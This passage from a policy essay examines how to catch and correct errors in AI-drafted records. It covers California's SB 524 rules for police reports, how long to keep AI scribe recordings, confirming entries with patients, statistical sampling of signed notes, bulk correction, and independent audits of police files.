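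At two hours per meeting, this would take 400 hours. That is a lot for one council, so councils that buy the same tool should share the work. They should also ask meeting participants for permission to keep the recordings, because the test needs repeating after major software updates. Participants in a discussion at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, noted that Ontario's results apply only to tools in use up to summer 2025 and that accuracy can change over time.

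### Marking AI text and linking it to its source

*California SB 524*, which covers police reports drafted with AI, has some of the most detailed legal rules on provenance. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Every police agency in the state must have a policy requiring these reports to name the AI program and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of the text. The officer must sign to verify that the facts are true. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage the AI processed.

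A defence lawyer who obtains both the AI's first draft and the final report can see where a false sentence came from. If an invented threat is in the first draft, the AI put it there and the officer missed it, but if it is only in the final report, the officer added it.

SB 524 requires the audit trail to identify the footage but doesn't require the agency to keep that footage for as long as the report, so ten years later the video might no longer exist. The law's definition of AI covers tools that draft from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not cover a chatbot that an officer types notes into. The law also doesn't require anyone to compare reports with the video, or to tell the people described in the reports that AI was involved.

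Public defenders sponsored the bill, and associations representing police chiefs and officers opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025). The bill's author argued that existing products already had the necessary features. That seems inconsistent with the EFF's finding that Draft One kept little provenance information, so some agencies may have had to change their software. Neither the law nor the committee's analysis provides a way to measure whether reports become more accurate.

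*San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that the department banned AI-written reports earlier in the year but asked companies on 31 July for information about a tool to write them. The department estimated the contract at $500,000 to $3 million and hoped that faster paperwork would let officers answer calls sooner. The California committee's analysis cites the only randomised trial it knew of, which found no measurable difference in writing time. Part of any such budget would be well spent on someone to compare finished reports with the video.

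Archivists give similar advice to office staff. State Records of South Australia, the state's archives agency, tells public bodies to declare when they have used AI to create a document and to keep evidence so they can later find out what went wrong.

Record systems can store the origin of each item and keep it attached when staff copy the item into a letter or another file. This helps more than a label on the whole document, which doesn't show which sentences to doubt. If AI ends up drafting nearly everything, readers will stop noticing the labels, but staff will still be able to use the stored information to find every entry that a faulty version of the software wrote.

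Software can also link each statement to its source passage, so that a reviewer can click on a sentence and hear the few seconds of conversation it came from. A doctor told the Californian committee about an HIV-positive patient whom an AI system had described as an "intravenous drug user". The patient had mentioned pine needles in their yard. With a link from the false phrase to that remark, a reviewer could have seen the mistake in seconds.

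Links are less useful for finding omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. The software could instead highlight parts of the transcript that the note doesn't use, though much of the highlighted text would be small talk. An AI system can also link a false statement to a real but irrelevant passage, and a busy reviewer may take the link as proof. Testers should open a sample of links and check that the passages support the statements.

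### How long to keep recordings

Police in California must keep the AI's first draft of a report for as long as they keep the report itself, while regulators in Canada want clinics to quickly delete the audio and transcript behind a medical note. According to BLG's *What health organizations need to know about the new AI scribe guidelines* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance in Ontario, British Columbia and Alberta, the usual practice is to delete them once a clinician has reviewed the note. The Ontario Medical Association advises doctors that vendors should keep them for no more than 30 days. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* also allows deletion after sign-off, unless the provider needs the material to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy.

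There are good reasons for this caution. A recording contains the patient's voice and everything said in the room, including remarks about relatives that a doctor would not write down. The Auditor General of Ontario describes a September 2024 breach at a hospital in which an unapproved AI tool recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. The GDPR requires organisations to limit the personal data they collect and to keep it no longer than necessary.

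Deleting the audio recording when a clinician signs off the note destroys the evidence needed to check whether the clinician missed an error. A clinician who misses an error approves the note as accurate, and that approval triggers the deletion. NHS England's guidance tells providers to pause deletion after an access request, but this is little help to a patient who reads the note a week after the audio was deleted.

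Record holders can reduce this conflict by treating audio and drafts differently. A first draft usually contains little that isn't in the final note, so keeping it adds less risk than keeping the audio. But it may contain a fabrication that the doctor removed, so record holders should keep it out of the ordinary chart that clinicians and summarising tools use.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep every audio recording for about 90 days after the patient can read the note, with access limited to people handling disputes and audits. Storage is cheap, since a 20-minute recording of speech takes up about 10 megabytes and 100,000 of them would fit on an ordinary hard drive. The main cost is protecting the recordings. Holders should suspend deletion of any recording that a patient disputes, and could keep a small random sample longer to check the software.

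A 90-day limit would still fail some people. A patient who first reads the note after four months would find the audio gone, and a recording stolen on day 80 would do harm that immediate deletion would have prevented. Shorter periods make more sense for therapy sessions, and longer ones for child protection interviews, where a court may need to know exactly what a child said.

### Asking the person to confirm an entry

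A note is easiest to correct before anyone has relied on it. At the end of an appointment, the doctor could read out the main facts or show them on the screen. The clinic could also send a short message listing what the note adds to the patient's record. Rebecca Green, the Australian patient whose AI-drafted letter mentioned psychedelic mushrooms, could have rejected that claim before it reached her family doctor.

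A list of diagnoses, drugs, allergies and other important facts is better than the full text, because few people will study two pages of medical notes. The message should also ask, "Did you tell us anything important that isn't here?" This question may be the only thing that prompts a patient to notice an omission. When an AI scribe has translated the conversation, NHS England suggests that someone who understands the other language may need to check the output.

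Some people won't reply, and the system should record their entries as "not confirmed". Many others will tap "yes" without reading, so a "yes" shouldn't count for much against someone who later disputes the entry. Otherwise, the hospital could use it to reject complaints.

The measure can also be dangerous. A violent partner might read a message about what a woman told her doctor, and a parent shouldn't necessarily see a child's allegation. In those cases the professional could confirm the entry privately with the person who made the statement.

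The earlier survey of people who read their notes suggests that patients would catch some errors this way, but it doesn't show what share. A hospital could measure that by sending the list to a randomly chosen half of its patients and comparing both groups' final notes with the recordings.

Estonia lets people check at any time how public bodies have used their data, through a service on the state portal described in the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*. People can see who looked at their data, when and for what purpose, according to the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian non-profit. A man might see that an agency he has never dealt with opened his file. The agency may have confused him with someone else, and he could ask about the match before it leads to a wrong decision.

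The tracker covers only databases whose owners have connected them to it, and an older account by e-Estonia, the country's digital government showcase, counted four core databases. A log of who opened a file also can't show whether the file contains errors. The e-Governance Academy reports that complaints and questions to Estonia's data protection regulator have tripled since 2018, and most are questions. The GDPR took effect that year, which could explain much of the rise, and these counts don't measure whether the registers contain fewer errors.

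### Sampling signed records

Checking a random sample of finished records can reveal errors that neither the professional nor the person concerned has noticed. The sample has to come from signed notes, as the UC Davis pilot shows. Physicians in the pilot found a potentially serious error in 19 of the 356 drafts they assessed, or 5.3%. If those drafts had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, would be about 3.4% to 8.2%. At those rates, roughly 260 to 620 of all 7,545 drafts would contain such an error.

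The true uncertainty is larger because the drafts were not a random sample. Taylor and colleagues report that most physicians assessed fewer than the 20 drafts requested, despite repeated reminders. Drafts from the same physician may also contain similar errors, so 356 drafts from at most 30 physicians provide less information than 356 drafts from 356 physicians.

The pilot didn't measure how many of these errors stayed in the signed notes. To find out, someone other than the author has to compare signed notes with the recordings. If the hospital has also kept the drafts, the same check will show how many of the AI's errors the authors caught.

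A low error rate takes a surprisingly large sample to establish. Suppose that 0.1% of signed notes contain a serious error. Each randomly chosen note then has a 99.9% chance of being free of one, and the chance that all of *n* notes are free of one is

0.999ⁿ

At 3,000 notes this falls to about 5%, so a hospital that finds no serious error in 3,000 random notes can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, if none of the checked records has an error, the highest plausible error rate is three divided by the number of records checked. The table assumes that each comparison takes 15 minutes.

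| Random records checked, with no serious error found | Highest plausible rate | Checking time | Serious errors that could remain per 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 15 hours | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 75 hours | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 750 hours | 100 |

The largest sample would take one full-time employee almost five months. If the checker found one serious error, the hospital would need to check about 4,700 records in total, and find no second error, to reach the same conclusion. UC Davis has more than 1.9 million patient encounters a year. If AI drafted a note for each of them and 0.1% of the notes had a serious error, that would still be about 1,900 notes a year.

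These calculations assume that the checkers spot every serious error. If they catch only 70%, the hospital needs about 4,300 clean records instead of 3,000. Two people could check some of the same notes separately to see how often one misses what the other finds.

When there are very many records, the required sample hardly depends on their total number, which helps a national health service. A small clinic that writes only 3,000 notes a year could check fewer, but would still need to check about 1,900. Clinics that use the same scribe can pool their samples, as long as they also watch for a clinic where staff sign every note without reading it.

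An average can also hide a problem that affects a minority. If 3% of visits involve an interpreter, a sample of 3,000 will include only about 90 of them. Even if all 90 notes had no errors, the error rate for those patients could be as high as 3%. The hospital should take a larger sample of only the visits with interpreters and report that result separately.

Some warning signs take almost no effort to collect. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how many notes physicians edit heavily and how many they leave untouched. If a doctor who used to change a tenth of the words stops changing any, the software may have improved, or the doctor may have stopped reading the notes. Checkers can select that doctor's notes for closer review, but should keep them out of the random sample so that it still represents ordinary notes.

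Existing guidance does not set such numbers. BLG reports that British Columbia's privacy regulator expects periodic audits, and NHS England recommends audits "where needed" to confirm that staff check the output. A hospital that reviewed only ten notes a year could claim to follow either.

### When a check finds a fault

Anyone who finds a false entry should look for its cause and search for other records with the same fault. When the London GP practice discovered the false diabetes diagnosis from "Health Hospital", it could have searched all its records for that name in minutes. But the AI could have invented a different hospital for the next patient, so the practice would also need to review other entries that the tool wrote around the same time. Staff can list those entries by software version, template and date if the practice has stored their provenance.

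Staff should stop relying on suspect items while they check them. The practice could pause automatic screening invitations based on diagnoses the tool coded, and show a warning to anyone who opens an affected chart. It shouldn't simply hide the items. If an AI-written note lists a penicillin allergy, for example, doctors should treat the allergy as real until someone has checked it.

Bulk correction can create new errors. Suppose a faulty template wrongly added diabetes to 100 charts and correctly recorded it in 3,500 others. Deleting every diabetes entry the template made would remove 35 true diagnoses for each false one. Staff could narrow the search to charts with no diabetes drug, abnormal blood test or earlier diagnosis, and have a clinician decide which of those entries to remove. They should try the correction on a small batch first and keep a log that lets them undo it.

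Of these measures, bulk review has the strongest evidence that it removes errors. Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed all the fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70% of them. In the Home Office's asylum pilot, its specialists read every AI summary and kept 9% from reaching decision-makers. Neither example shows how many errors the reviewers missed. The guidance on labels and human review cites no comparable count of errors prevented.

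The record holder should then tell the people affected, although the GDPR doesn't clearly require it to. The holder has to tell anyone it sent the data to about a correction, but it has to tell the person who those recipients are only if the person asks. The GDPR's rules on data breaches cover failures of security, and a false sentence in an AI-written note usually isn't one. A hospital could therefore find and correct 100 false diagnoses without telling the patients that an insurer had already used them.

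A useful letter would state the false entry, the dates it was in the record, the organisations that received it and any decisions the holder is reconsidering. It should also offer a phone number for people who think the correction is wrong. If the entry is sensitive, such as a false report of drug use, the letter should only ask the person to log in or call, in case someone else opens it. Holders can fix trivial errors without a letter, because writing to 10,000 people about a misspelled street name would waste money and cause needless worry.

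### Who should audit closed records

A police force that looks for errors in its own intelligence files risks embarrassment and failed prosecutions, and the people in those files can't check its work, so someone outside the force has to sample the files. West Midlands Police in England included an AI hallucination in an intelligence report before a football match, according to *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Browne Jacobson. The intelligence report assessed a match, not an individual, but officers could use the same tools to write about individuals.

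The existing bodies that could audit these records have different weaknesses. California's Department of Justice audits the state's gang database but also runs it. An auditor general is more independent but can usually only recommend changes. In the EU, data protection regulators can inspect police data without being asked. They may be the best choice there if they get the security-cleared staff to do it.

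Auditors should choose the files themselves, because an agency that picks them can leave out the worst. They need the source material as well as the AI-written entries. When information came from an informant, they may be able to check only whether the entry matches what the informant said, not whether it is true. Auditors also need the power to make the agency restrict or correct an entry, and to check more files when the same fault could affect other people.

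The timing of audits matters as much as legal powers. If a force deletes routine video after a few months, an auditor who visits every two years will find little to compare with the entries. It would be better to sample new entries every month and suspend deletion of their source material.

Checking records against their sources need not be expensive for a small database. Californian agencies added 1,600 records to the gang database in the year to September 2024. If checking each one took an hour, a single employee could check almost all of them in a year. Large watchlists and police intelligence systems would need random samples, with extra checks on entries that have led to an arrest or a refused job.

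Auditors can publish how many entries they checked, how many failed and how many the agency corrected, without naming anyone. They should also trace what officials did because of each false entry. A man who was refused a security clearance may never learn that a fabricated sentence was the reason, but the auditor can require the agency to reconsider his application.
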